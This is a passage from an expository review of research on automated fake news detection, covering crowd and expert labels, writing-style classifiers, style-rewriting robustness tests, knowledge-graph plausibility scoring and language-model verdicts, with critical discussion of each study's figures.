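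Averaging many judges has the same limitation. Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists into a single "composite judge", whose accuracy was 0.35. Consistency rose from 0.77 to 0.89, but G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72, because the psychologists shared many of their mistakes. An equation fitted to the composite judge was slightly less accurate, at 0.33, since averaging had already removed most of the noise. However, the equation needs the psychologists' ratings only when it is being fitted, while averaging needs all 29 people to rate every new case.

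Neither method is a good substitute for the true outcomes when they are available. An equation that Goldberg fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, though that figure is slightly inflated because he fitted and tested it on the same patients. He recommended modelling the judge only when there are no outcomes to learn from. For news, fact-checkers' verdicts provide some outcomes, but they cover few stories and tend to arrive late. Good judges' verdicts would be most useful as training data for new topics that fact-checkers haven't reached.

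### Crowds as teachers

Expert judges are scarce, so researchers have turned to crowds of ordinary people. Buntain and Golbeck (2017), in *Automatically Identifying Fake News in Popular Twitter Threads*, trained detectors to predict people's assessments of accuracy. One of their two datasets, CREDBANK, has credibility ratings from 30 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for each of more than 1,000 events discussed on Twitter. A detector trained this way models the raters' combined judgement, so it can be no better than they are where most of them are wrong in the same direction.

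For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of non-experts' judgements of statements on platforms for small online jobs and found that they often agreed with experts' verdicts. The judgements' quality depended on timing and on the workers' experience. Soprano also asked workers to rate statements on seven dimensions of truthfulness instead of one, and reports that this helped models predict the truth.

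These results provide little evidence about intuition, because the workers also searched the web and cited pages to support their answers. They were doing small fact-checks, and their verdicts may make excellent training labels, but a program given only the statement lacks the evidence behind those verdicts.

Crowds can also help if a detector treats their reactions as evidence instead of as the right answer. *Limiting the Spread of Fake News on Social Media Platforms* (2018) describes a system, Credulix, that does this. For each user, it records how many fact-checked true and false items the user saw, and how many of each the user shared. It uses these counts to estimate how likely the user is to share a true item and how likely to share a false one. When a new item appears, Credulix uses the reactions of everyone who has seen it to calculate the probability that it is fake.

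Here is a simplified version with made-up numbers. Suppose one story in ten is false, so the odds that a new story is false are 1 to 9. Two users who have usually shared 40 percent of false stories and 10 percent of true ones both share it. Each of them makes the odds of falsehood 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 times higher. Two more careful users, who share 10 percent of false stories and 40 percent of true ones, see the story and leave it alone. Each of them multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The result is

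1/9 × 4 × 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 4

or odds of 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

The users don't have to explain their judgements, and the program doesn't analyse the story. This method also avoids the problem of shared mistakes, because a person who reliably falls for false news is as informative as one who reliably avoids it. However, someone has to fact-check enough items to establish each user's record. The multiplication also assumes that users react independently. If the two credulous users are friends who share everything the other posts, the second share adds almost no evidence, and 0.8 is too high.

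Readers' belief in a story can also serve as evidence of whether it is fake. In *Understanding News Consumers' Perceptions of Believability* (2025), annotators labelled 14,535 Twitter comments on real and fake news by whether the commenter seemed to believe the story. The researchers trained models to predict belief from the style and emotion of the news and from traits of the users. Adding information about believability to existing fake news detectors improved them.

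This doesn't mean that the commenters were good judges, because a detector trained on veracity labels can learn any relationship between belief and truth, including a tendency to believe a certain kind of false story. Comments also have drawbacks as data, since they exist only once a story has begun to spread, and commenters may not be typical of readers.

### Eyes, heartbeats and brain waves

If people know more than they can report, some of that knowledge may show in their physical responses. *Human Brains Can't Detect Fake News* (Arisoy, Mandal and Saxena, 2022) cites studies in which brain activity differed between real and fraudulent websites even though participants could barely tell the two apart. A similar response to fake news could in principle provide labels that no questionnaire would produce.

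Lutz and colleagues had students read 20 real and 20 fake articles chosen from PolitiFact's fact-checks, and paid them 50 euro cents for each correct verdict. An eye tracker counted fixations, the brief pauses in which a reader takes in text, as a measure of mental effort. Electrodes measured heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls under stress. The 40 students with usable data were right 73 percent of the time.

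The students made about eight fewer fixations on a fake article than on a real one, after the researchers allowed for reading time, length and several other factors. Their reactions also varied with the wording. For example, fake articles with more analytic words were associated with signs of discomfort in the students' heartbeats.

It would be hard to build a detector on this. Lutz and colleagues warn that more fixations don't imply a better judgement, since people may also look harder when they are unsure. Their statistical model allowed for differences between students but not between individual articles. With only 20 articles of each kind, a few unusually dull fake ones could account for some of the gap, and the gap might not appear with another 20 of each.

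Arisoy and colleagues found no reliable difference in brain activity between people reading real articles and people reading fake ones. They recorded 19 people with a consumer headset that measures electrical activity at the scalp, while each person read 40 articles for 30 seconds each. Brain activity during reading differed clearly from activity at rest. Between real and fake articles, one frequency band showed a barely significant difference (p = 0.049), which was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for making many comparisons.

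They also trained several standard classifiers on the recordings. With all the features, the best F1 score was 0.47, slightly below the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing. It rose to 0.61 after they searched for the most useful subset of features, but in such a small sample, a search can easily find a combination that works by luck.

The paper's title goes much further than its evidence. The participants identified only 53 percent of the articles correctly, so the headset may have had little successful detection to pick up. The labels were also doubtful, because an article counted as fake if it came from a site on a list of "alternative" outlets. A better experiment would use individually checked articles and readers who can tell real from fake, like the students in Lutz and colleagues' study.

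Even then, a bodily signal would have to provide information that the reader's own verdict doesn't, and the verdict is much cheaper to collect. Neither study tested whether it does. For now, asking people whether they think a story is true, even when they insist they are only guessing, is a more promising way to capture what they can't explain than attaching sensors to them.

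## Can writing style reveal false news?

Bad writing is probably the easiest of readers' cues for a program to measure, because the text is always available and a computer can quickly count its words and punctuation marks. Many early fake news detectors relied on style for this reason. They often did much better than guessing, but it is less clear that they were detecting falsehood.

### Turning bad writing into numbers

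Here are two invented passages of 25 words each.

> Doctors are FURIOUS! A spice in your kitchen can beat diabetes in nine days. Big Pharma does NOT want you to know this. Share now!

> A small trial found that turmeric lowered blood sugar slightly in adults with diabetes, researchers said Monday. They cautioned that the effect might not last.

A simple program could produce these counts:

| | First passage | Second passage |
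| --- | --- | --- |
| Exclamation marks | 2 | 0 |
| Words in capitals, ignoring "A" | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| "You" and "your" | 2 (8%) | 0 |
| Words per sentence | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| Words of three or more syllables | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |

The last two rows are all that the Gunning-Fog index needs. Its formula is

0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The first passage scores 0.4 × (6.25 + 8) = 5.7 and the second 0.4 × (12.5 + 12) = 9.8. The score roughly corresponds to the years of schooling a reader needs, so the second passage is about four school years harder. (In practice, people use the index on longer texts, because one long word changes the score a lot in a passage this short.)

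If the writer made up the trial, the second passage is false, but none of these numbers changes.

Other features need more software. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, and a parser represents the grammar of each sentence as a tree, whose depth is a measure of complexity. Many detectors also use n-grams, which are runs of one or more words, such as "Big Pharma". Detectors usually give more weight to n-grams that are frequent in the article and rare in others.

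Newer detectors mostly use learned representations. BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019, turn an article into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on articles labelled true or false until the numbers help to separate the two. The individual numbers don't correspond to named features, and they mix information about style with information about topics, people and places.

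### The first style detectors

Horne and Adalı (2017), in *This Just In*, computed dozens of named features for American political news. Their main collection had 75 true, 75 false and 75 satirical stories. For each classifier, they kept only the four features that had differed most between the groups. The title classifier used average word length, a readability score, the number of nouns, and the share of very common words such as "the" and "on". It distinguished true from false titles 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The body-text classifier used the numbers of words, nouns and quotations and a measure of vocabulary variety, and it was right 71 percent of the time.

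Fake news titles tended to be longer, with more capitals and more names. One began "BREAKING BOMBSHELL: NYPD Blows Whistle on New Hillary Emails" and then listed five kinds of alleged crime. A typical real news title was "Preexisting Conditions and Republican Plans to Replace Obamacare". Horne and Adalı think fake news puts its main claims in the title because many people read no further.

Titles had a less clear advantage over bodies in a second collection, 71 stories that had done well on Facebook before the 2016 election. The classifier scored 71 percent on titles, against a baseline of 49 percent, and 77 percent on bodies, against a baseline of 57 percent. All these scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers seem to have chosen the features using the same stories they tested the classifier on.

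Their conclusion that false articles are more repetitive also conflicts with their data. The false articles had a higher type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words), which means less repetition. The higher ratio may come from length, since the false articles were shorter and a short article has less room to repeat words like "the" and "said".

Pérez-Rosas and colleagues compared whole families of features in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*. The published version reports accuracy of up to 76 percent. The 2017 preprint, which used 200 Celebrity articles, gives these results for each family:

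| Features | FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readability | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Punctuation | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Word categories and punctuation | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Grammar | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Everything together | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Two human readers | 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.80 and 0.77 |

The program with all features did slightly better than the two readers on general news but worse on celebrity news. Readability was the best family of features on FakeNewsAMT but no better than chance on the other dataset. On FakeNewsAMT, it probably detected differences in how journalists and online workers write. The researchers had asked the workers to write like journalists and thought they mostly succeeded. But one false item, about a games console, ends with advice to "rush out and get yours today", which few news reporters would write.

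Some cues pointed in opposite directions in different datasets. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues found more punctuation in the false items of FakeNewsAMT, while Horne and Adalı found less in false articles. Horne and Adalı describe their feature as the number of marks, so their true articles may have had more partly because they were longer. False items in FakeNewsAMT also used more positive words, while the false stories from Facebook were more negative than the true ones. A classifier trained on one of these collections would learn some weights with the wrong sign for another, and accuracy fell sharply when Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained on one of their datasets and tested on the other.

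### Detecting partisanship instead of falsehood

In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) used stylometry, the measurement of writing style, to test whether false news has a style of its own or merely shares its publishers' style. They collected 1,627 articles that nine publishers had posted on Facebook over seven weekdays in September 2016. Three publishers were mainstream, three were on the hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) left and three on the hyperpartisan right.

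Journalists at BuzzFeed had checked each article individually. Potthast and colleagues counted an article as fake if the journalists rated it mostly false or a mixture of true and false. They tested the classifier only on publishers absent from its training data, so it could not score well by learning a publisher's house style.

The classifier separated hyperpartisan from mainstream articles fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.78 for the hyperpartisan class. The researchers then trained classifiers to tell fake from real articles among the hyperpartisan ones alone. Accuracy was only 0.55, and the best F1 score for fake articles was 0.46, lower than the 0.56 a program would have scored by calling every article fake.

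The publishers' numbers show how easily the two tasks get confused. A program that flagged every hyperpartisan article and no others would flag 749 of the 1,563 articles that made factual claims, including 291 of the 299 fake ones. It would catch 97 percent of the fake news and be 70 percent accurate overall without checking any facts. If the researchers had taken all their false stories from hyperpartisan publishers and all their true ones from mainstream publishers, as many dataset builders in effect do, the same program would be 100 percent accurate.

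Left-wing and right-wing publishers also wrote in similar styles. When Potthast and colleagues trained a classifier only on right-wing and mainstream articles, it grouped 74 percent of left-wing articles with the right-wing ones. In the reverse test, the figure was 66 percent. The classifier seems to have learned a style of one-sided writing that doesn't depend much on which side the writer is on.

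Genre causes similar confusion. Using body text, Horne and Adalı could tell satire from real news 91 percent of the time, but from fake news only 67 percent of the time. They concluded that fake news resembles satire more than real news. Potthast and colleagues instead found that fake news was closer in style to real news than to satire. They measured similarity by repeatedly removing the most useful features from a classifier, since a fast drop in accuracy suggests that two kinds of text have similar styles.

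The choice of sources may explain the disagreement. Horne and Adalı took fake stories from sites known for fabrication, while Potthast and colleagues took nearly all of theirs from partisan publishers that also ran many true stories. If this difference explains the disagreement, neither study found a general style of false news, and each result mainly describes the publishers in its sample.

### When a machine writes both the true and the false text

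A style cue also has to be hard to imitate. In the preprint of their study, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) were optimistic about this, describing writing style as "just as difficult to be manipulated" as it is to represent in a computer. But some hoaxers could already imitate genuine articles well. Kumar and Shah (2018), in *False Information on Web and Social Media*, describe an experiment with 320 pairs of Wikipedia articles, each containing one hoax and one genuine article. Paid workers identified the hoax 66 percent of the time. They tended to trust long hoaxes with many references and to distrust short genuine articles with few.

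Language models make imitation easy, but they also raise a new problem, because honest and dishonest writers can use the same model. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well a style detector works when both do, using Grover, a language model trained on news, and a detector built from it.

In their first experiment, the researchers had Grover answer questions about CNN articles. Annotators marked each answer as true or false, and the researchers trained the detector on some of the answers and tested it on others. It was right 71 percent of the time, but false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier that used only length was right 56 percent of the time. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was 62 percent.

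In the second experiment, the researchers altered *New York Times* articles by deleting some instances of "not" and "no" and adding the same number in other places where another language model, GPT-2, rated a negation as likely. In one altered report, Betsy DeVos, then the nominee for US education secretary, suggested that some school officials should not be allowed guns to fend off grizzly bears, the opposite of her actual suggestion. The detector was right 53 percent of the time when the researchers changed two negations and 65 percent of the time when they changed ten.

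The same kind of detector was much better at identifying machine-written text than at judging whether text was true. It was right 95 percent of the time even when a machine had added only one sentence to a human-written article.

Two volunteers also tried the first task. One had only the text and got a macro F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and got 0.84. Two people are too few to establish how much searching helps, but the gap between their scores is large.

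Some labels in the negation experiment were unreliable. The changes had reversed the meaning of only 60 percent of the altered articles that volunteers missed, so some of the "false" articles may have been true. The models are also very old. Still, the main problem doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the same program writes both true and false text under the same instructions, there is little reason to expect their styles to differ.

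However, different instructions may leave traces in the text. *Beyond Belief* (2026) compares neutral paragraphs with misinformation that the same two language models wrote on request. Vague phrases such as "some experts" and "in recent months" appeared 0.90 to 1.68 times per paragraph in the misinformation, depending on the topic, and never in the neutral text. The cue is sensible because vague claims are hard to check. But honest reporters also write "in recent months", and a propagandist could easily remove the cue by asking the model for a named expert and a date.

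### Mistaking AI writing for falsehood

A detector can also fail by treating AI writing itself as a sign of falsehood. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) added false stories written by ChatGPT to the PolitiFact and GossipCop collections, then trained ten detectors and tested them on stories from both. The detectors caught 98 to 100 percent of ChatGPT's false stories, but only 30 to 78 percent of those written by people.

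The researchers also had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles. The detectors classified only 24 to 60 percent of the paraphrases as true, although the facts were the same and the annotators found the paraphrases about as readable and believable as the originals.

The cause was mostly the training data. Every AI-written article in it was false, so AI style perfectly predicted falsehood. When Su and colleagues added paraphrased true articles to the training data, the detectors correctly classified 88 to 97 percent of such articles as true. In 19 of 20 cases, they also caught more of the false stories written by people.

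This is a good remedy, but the main before-and-after comparison leaves out AI-written false stories, which the detectors may have caught so easily only because of the shortcut. A simpler experiment by the same team suggests a drawback. When the researchers removed features that separated ChatGPT's false stories from human-written ones in GossipCop, a classifier caught 87 percent of ChatGPT's false stories, down from 96, and 54 percent of human-written false stories, up from 47. It correctly labeled 72 percent of human-written true stories, down from 77.

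AI authorship is a poor sign of falsehood if honest publishers use AI too. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI-written articles rose by 79 percent on mainstream sites and 342 percent on misinformation sites from January 2022 to April 2023. These growth rates don't show what share of AI-written articles were false.

The marks of AI writing also change. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that many of the marks earlier researchers proposed depend strongly on the model and the kind of text. A detector trained on ChatGPT text from 2023 may therefore miss text from a newer model.

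### Changing the style and keeping the story

The most direct way to test a style detector is to rewrite an article without changing its facts. In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, rewrite false test articles in the style of CNN and true ones in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They used the PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN datasets, the last of which contains reliable news as well as satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

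The table gives macro F1 before and after the rewriting for three of the detectors that Wu and colleagues tested. They asked LLaMA2-13B, a language model, for verdicts without training it on labelled articles (zero-shot). SheepDog is their own detector.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
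| SheepDog | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

Losses across the ten existing detectors that Wu and colleagues trained ranged from about 3 to 32 points. Losses on GossipCop were small, perhaps because its true and false stories are both celebrity news and have similar styles.

SheepDog starts from RoBERTa and changes the training. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article once in a sober tone and once in a sensational or emotional tone. Training penalises the detector for a wrong verdict on the original and for giving the rewrites a different verdict from the one it gives the original, so style stops being useful for prediction. The detector also learns to predict which problems GPT-3.5 found in each false article, such as a lack of credible sources.

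Nearly all of SheepDog's improvement came from the rewritten versions. Removing them cut its score on the rewritten LUN articles from 0.86 to 0.53, about the same as plain RoBERTa's, while removing the list of problems lowered it only to 0.85.

SheepDog's results are impressive, but GPT-3.5 wrote both the training and test rewrites, so the detector was trained on text similar to the text used to attack it. Rewrites by a different model or a skilled human editor might reduce its accuracy more. A detector that ignores style may still rely on topics or names that happen to be more common in the false stories in its training data.

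He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FactGuard*, use a language model to extract the events from an article, so that its original wording has less influence on the verdict. They report better accuracy and robustness than existing methods on two benchmark datasets.

Rewriting tests assume that a rewritten article keeps the original's true-or-false label. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (2026) states this assumption openly. It is reasonable for a light change of tone, but a model that makes a true story sensational may exaggerate it until it is no longer true. A detector that then correctly labels the story false would be marked wrong.

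The test by Wu and colleagues also combines two kinds of rewrite. A propagandist has an obvious reason to make a false story sound like CNN, but hardly anyone would want to make a true story sound like tabloid gossip. Results in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh and Goyal, 2026) suggest that the sensational rewrites may matter more. Singh and Goyal tested three small language models zero-shot on three datasets, and sensational or emotional rewrites caused nearly all of the damage.

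Under the strongest attack, these models did worse than guessing, but their confidence scores stayed as high as before. A platform that sends only low-confidence verdicts to human moderators would therefore miss many of these errors.

Larger and newer models seem less sensitive to style, at least in one small test. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested models on 50 true entertainment stories before and after a rewrite in the style of hard news. The rewrite didn't lower the share of stories called fake, as it should have if the gossipy style had counted against them. That share rose from 22 to 32 percent for GPT-5.2 and from 2 to 4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed at 10 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. With only 50 stories, the increases could be due to chance. The experiment included no false stories, so it doesn't show whether a hard-news style makes false stories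 more likely to pass as true.

### Where style still helps

Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, argues in a blog post that people should identify fake news by looking for other sources rather than by looking more closely at the article. He adds that detectors of this kind will only lead to more convincing fake news.

He is right that style can't confirm a story. But searching for other sources takes time, and a new story may not have any yet, while a program can assess style as soon as an article appears. Much false news is also likely to remain careless or sensational, because many of the people who produce it want clicks and don't particularly care about fooling a classifier. If sensational titles encourage people to share false stories, producers who switch to sober prose may lose some readers, which would be a benefit even if the detector missed their stories.

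Potthast and colleagues suggest using style as a first filter that picks out hyperpartisan articles for human fact-checkers. Their classifier flagged 89 percent of hyperpartisan articles and 38 percent of mainstream ones. As a rough estimate from these figures, if the classifier's mistakes were unrelated to whether an article was true, fact-checkers would read about 976 of the 1,563 articles with factual content (62 percent) and find about 262 of the 299 fake ones (88 percent).

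That usefully reduces the reading for fact-checkers who have more articles than they can read. But the flags would be a very poor basis for removing articles automatically, because almost three-quarters of the flagged articles would be true.

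## Can a machine tell whether a story is plausible?

Rewriting a false story in sober prose doesn't change what it claims, and readers often reject a story because the claim seems unlikely. Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023), in *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, collect several definitions of plausibility. The most useful one for news is how well a scenario fits what the judge already knows. In one of their examples, a bottle rolls off a shelf. It is plausible that the bottle smashed on the floor, because most people have seen glass break, but implausible that it melted, although it might melt if the room were as hot as an oven.

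Plausibility is different from truth. The true report about Betsy DeVos, guns and grizzly bears sounds like satire. An invented report that a town council had postponed a vote on parking charges until Thursday would not look wrong, because it fits everything a reader knows about councils. Plausibility is also hard to use as a cue in news, because editors pick events partly for being unusual.

When people check a story against what they "already know", they also check it against things they merely believe. Klein and colleagues cite research suggesting that emotions, biases and past experiences affect these judgements, and that people find an event more plausible when they can easily recall similar ones. Someone who has read ten false stories about a politician's scandals will therefore find the eleventh more plausible. The students who trusted stories that matched their opinion of the Clintons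 probably made this kind of mistake. A machine needs its own background knowledge and a way to measure how well a story fits it, and either can be faulty.

### Paths in a knowledge graph

One approach is to store facts as a network. *Computational Fact Checking from Knowledge Networks* (Ciampaglia, Shiralkar and colleagues, 2015) describes a network built from the facts in Wikipedia's infoboxes, the panels of basic information beside many articles. Its 3 million nodes are people, places and other things, and each of its about 23 million links is a fact that connects two of them.

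The input is a simple claim with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Rome", "is the capital of", "Italy". The program looks for paths from the subject to the object and gives each path a score:

score = 1 / (1 + log k₁ + log k₂ + …)

Here k₁, k₂ and so on are the number of links each node between the two ends of a path has. The output is the score of the best path. If a direct link joins the two ends, there are no nodes between them and the score is 1.

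The formula gives lower scores to paths through well-connected nodes because a connection through them means little. With natural logarithms, a path through one node with 10 links scores 1 / (1 + 2.3) = 0.30, while a path through one node with 100,000 links scores 1 / (1 + 11.5) = 0.08. For the claim that Barack Obama is a Muslim, the best path ran through very general nodes such as Canada, so the claim got a low score.

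Ciampaglia and colleagues tested the method on film directors, presidents' spouses and the capitals of countries and US states. They removed the direct links for the true statements, so the program had to rely on indirect paths. True statements scored higher than false ones with a probability of 95 to 100 percent, depending on the subject. (The original article gave 61 percent for one subject, which Ciampaglia and colleagues' *Correction* (2015) changed to 100.)

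These results are less impressive than they look, because the false statements were made by pairing things mechanically, as in "Rome is the capital of India", and people who invent news choose more plausible lies. The method also ignores the predicate, so "Sydney is the capital of Australia" would get a perfect score if the network contained any direct link between Sydney and Australia. It can't handle "not" either. In a harder test, on statements from Wikipedia's text about people's degrees and universities, the scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.17 and 0.09.

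News also changes faster than the network. *Automated assessment of biological database assertions using the scientific literature* points out that methods like this one need a suitable graph for each field and constant updates, so they may fail on new facts. An indirect path might still show that a new claim is plausible, but most news claims are too complicated to express as a subject, a predicate and an object.

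### The probability of a sentence

A language model doesn't need anyone to build a graph. It learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a claim as input, it can calculate how probable each token was after the ones before it. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of the whole claim. Longer claims almost always have lower probabilities, so researchers often use perplexity, which adjusts for length:

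perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A higher perplexity means the text was less predictable for the model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the first five words of "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" have a combined probability of 0.0001 and that "Paris" has a probability of 0.8. The claim's probability is then 0.00008 and its perplexity is 4.8. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.002, ending the claim with "Rome" instead gives a perplexity of 13. A detector could flag claims whose perplexity is above some cut-off.

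People seem to judge plausibility in a loosely similar way. Klein and colleagues describe experiments in which people found scenarios more plausible when the words in them usually occur in similar contexts. But wording can be unusual for reasons unrelated to truth. A true claim gets a low probability if it uses odd phrasing or names an obscure person, and a popular myth may get a high one because many people have repeated it.

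Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested both measures on nine datasets of short claims. One dataset recorded how popular each person or thing was, and both measures failed on the least-known ones. This is a serious problem for news, which often involves people who were unknown the day before.

### Asking for a verdict

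The simplest method is to give a language model the story and ask whether it is true, for example by telling it to answer 1 for fake and 0 for real. The model uses the same next-token prediction as before, but now it predicts an answer to a question about the claim. It outputs a label or a rating, often with reasons. In the zero-shot version, the model gets no labelled examples or guidance on which facts or cues should count.

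This works better than measuring the claim's probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared the methods by how often they ranked a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. Guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 67.5% |
| Probability of the claim | 68.8% |
| Direct verdict | 72.0% |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal numbers | 73.3% |
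| Direct verdict with web search results | 77.5% |
| Direct verdict from GPT-4.1 | 84.0% |

The first five rows are averages over three small models with up to about 8 billion parameters, while GPT-4.1 is a much larger OpenAI model from 2025. The prompt for the small models' direct verdicts included ten examples, so those verdicts weren't strictly zero-shot. Newer models have since replaced all four. The size of GPT-4.1's lead suggests that a plausibility check depends heavily on how much the model knows. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) also found that models could settle many claims from stored knowledge alone.

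*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that when models give direct verdicts, small changes to the prompt can cause large swings in accuracy on identical claims, and the models often make up plausible-sounding justifications. It instead ignores the verdict and trains a classifier on the numbers computed inside the model as it processes the claim. INTRA, by Vazhentsev and colleagues, is a method of this kind and appears in the fourth row of the table. It beat the direct verdict by only 1.3 points on average, and it needs labelled claims for training.

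### News from after the training data ends

A language model's training data ends at a certain date, called its training cut-off. If a prime minister resigned the following week, a true report about her successor would conflict with that data. Search can supply the missing facts, but without it the model can assess the report only by how plausible it is.

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. The researchers collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. About a third of the claims were real, a third fake and a third ambiguous. One of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, has a knowledge cut-off of August 2025, before the events happened. The researchers gave each model the titles, sources and dates of web pages available three days before the event, on the day, or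 three days after it.

GPT-5.1 gave the right final label for 52 percent of claims with the earliest pages and 81 percent with the latest. GPT-5.2 scored 48 and 77 percent. Guessing among three labels would score about 33 percent, so the early results might seem to show that plausibility helps predict the label even before the event.

The models' scores probably show very little of this ability. The annotators judged that the early pages were enough to settle only 694 claims. A model that never guessed would get those right, answer "ambiguous" to everything else, and also be right about the 1,473 claims that really were ambiguous, for a score of about 49 percent. GPT-5.1 seems to have guessed more often than GPT-5.2, and its score was only four points higher.

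Xu and colleagues also scored the models on whether they recognised that the early evidence was insufficient. GPT-5.2 was 81 percent accurate and GPT-5.1 was 68 percent accurate, both below the 84 percent that a program would have scored by always answering "ambiguous". Newer models with later knowledge cut-offs have since replaced both, but news published after a model's cut-off will still be new to it.

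The cut-off also makes old tests unreliable. A model may have been trained on both the articles in FakeNewsNet and the fact-checks that debunked them, so a high zero-shot score could come from memorization. To address this, Xu and colleagues use new events each month and replace real names with invented ones. If changing "Trump" to "Wannetta" throughout a claim and its evidence changes the verdict, the model was probably relying on memorized information about Trump.

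### Do the verdicts rest on knowledge or on surface signs?

A model could score well by recognising a false claim, or by detecting capitals and angry adjectives. Tai, Patni and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers*, looked for evidence in the reasons a model gave. They collected 415 articles and videos that US state legislators had shared on Facebook in 2020 and 2021. All came from outlets with a poor record for accuracy, but human coders who checked each item judged only 65 percent to be misleading.

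This is a better test than most, because a model can't do well just by giving unreliable outlets low ratings. A program that labelled every item misleading would get a macro F1 of about 0.39. GPT-4o, rating credibility from 1 to 5 without any examples, scored 0.82, and Gemma 2, a small Google model, scored 0.80. Both models have long been superseded, so the scores are better evidence that the method works than of how well it works now.

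GPT-4o did much worse when it rated its own summaries of the items, dropping 25 points to 0.57. This conflicts with the claim in Tai and colleagues' abstract that summaries could save effort "without sacrificing accuracy". The drop suggests that GPT-4o relied on things that a summary leaves out, such as tone, sources and details, but a summary may also leave out the misleading part. The researchers found that summaries sharing more words with the original generally led to fewer errors, which fits either explanation.

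They then sorted GPT-4o's reasons for its ratings of the full items into eleven kinds. An item could have several.

| Reason | Items | How well it went with correct ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Details and evidence | 315 | Fairly well, especially for misleading items |
| Quality of references | 176 | Fairly well, especially for misleading items |
| Biased or emotional language | 170 | Better for misleading than for reliable items |
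| Reputation of the source | 99 | Fairly well, especially for misleading items |
| Quotations | 76 | Poorly, especially for misleading items |
| Balance | 59 | Better for misleading than for reliable items |
| Opinion instead of fact | 45 | Better for misleading than for reliable items |
| Misleading framing | 24 | Right all 24 times, always for misleading items |
| Formal language and structure | 23 | Fairly well, especially for misleading items |
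| Link to legislative work | 14 | Too few to assess |
| Self-promotion | 7 | Too few to assess |

Quotations failed as a cue because GPT-4o tended to treat direct quotes from public figures as credible, and these politicians were sharing false statements by public figures. Framing did best, but it appeared in GPT-4o's responses for only 24 items, mostly about elections and COVID-19, topics on which fact-checkers had already done a lot of work.

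Tai and colleagues conclude that the model relied on formal criteria and wording "rather than a true understanding of veracity". Their categories don't separate the two so cleanly. "Details and evidence", by far the most common reason, covers whether an item names people and places, which is a surface sign, but also whether its claims match known events or have already been debunked, which takes knowledge. The model also generated these reasons itself, so they may not describe what determined the rating.

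### Does plausibility replace verification?

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that when people delegate judgement to language models, surface plausibility replaces verification and creates an illusion of knowledge, which they call "epistemia". *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the argument to language models in general, describing them as systems that complete patterns and don't form beliefs.

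Loru and colleagues had six models rate 2,286 English-language news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They compared the ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose experts rate news sites. The models correctly identified 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate on reliable outlets, and the two worst, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, wrongly rated 32 and 35 percent of them as unreliable. All six models have since been superseded. They also rated outlets rather than individual stories, so the results are only indirect evidence of whether a model can tell that a story is false.

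When the researchers gave the models only an outlet's web address, GPT-4o mini's F1 score fell slightly, from 0.79 to 0.77, and that of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash fell moderately, from 0.86 to 0.78. Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may not be evaluating the content. That is a fair reading, but the result fits poorly with the idea that surface plausibility drives the verdict, because a web address contains almost no text to judge. The models had probably learned the outlets' reputations. People also use this second-hand knowledge, and it is often a good guide for well-known outlets.

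The evidence from keywords is weaker. The models associated unreliable outlets with words like "deep state" and "trump", and reliable ones with "local news". But the researchers had asked for keywords to explain each rating, so this doesn't show that the words caused the ratings. A better experiment would change the words while keeping the outlet the same, or change the outlet while keeping the words the same.

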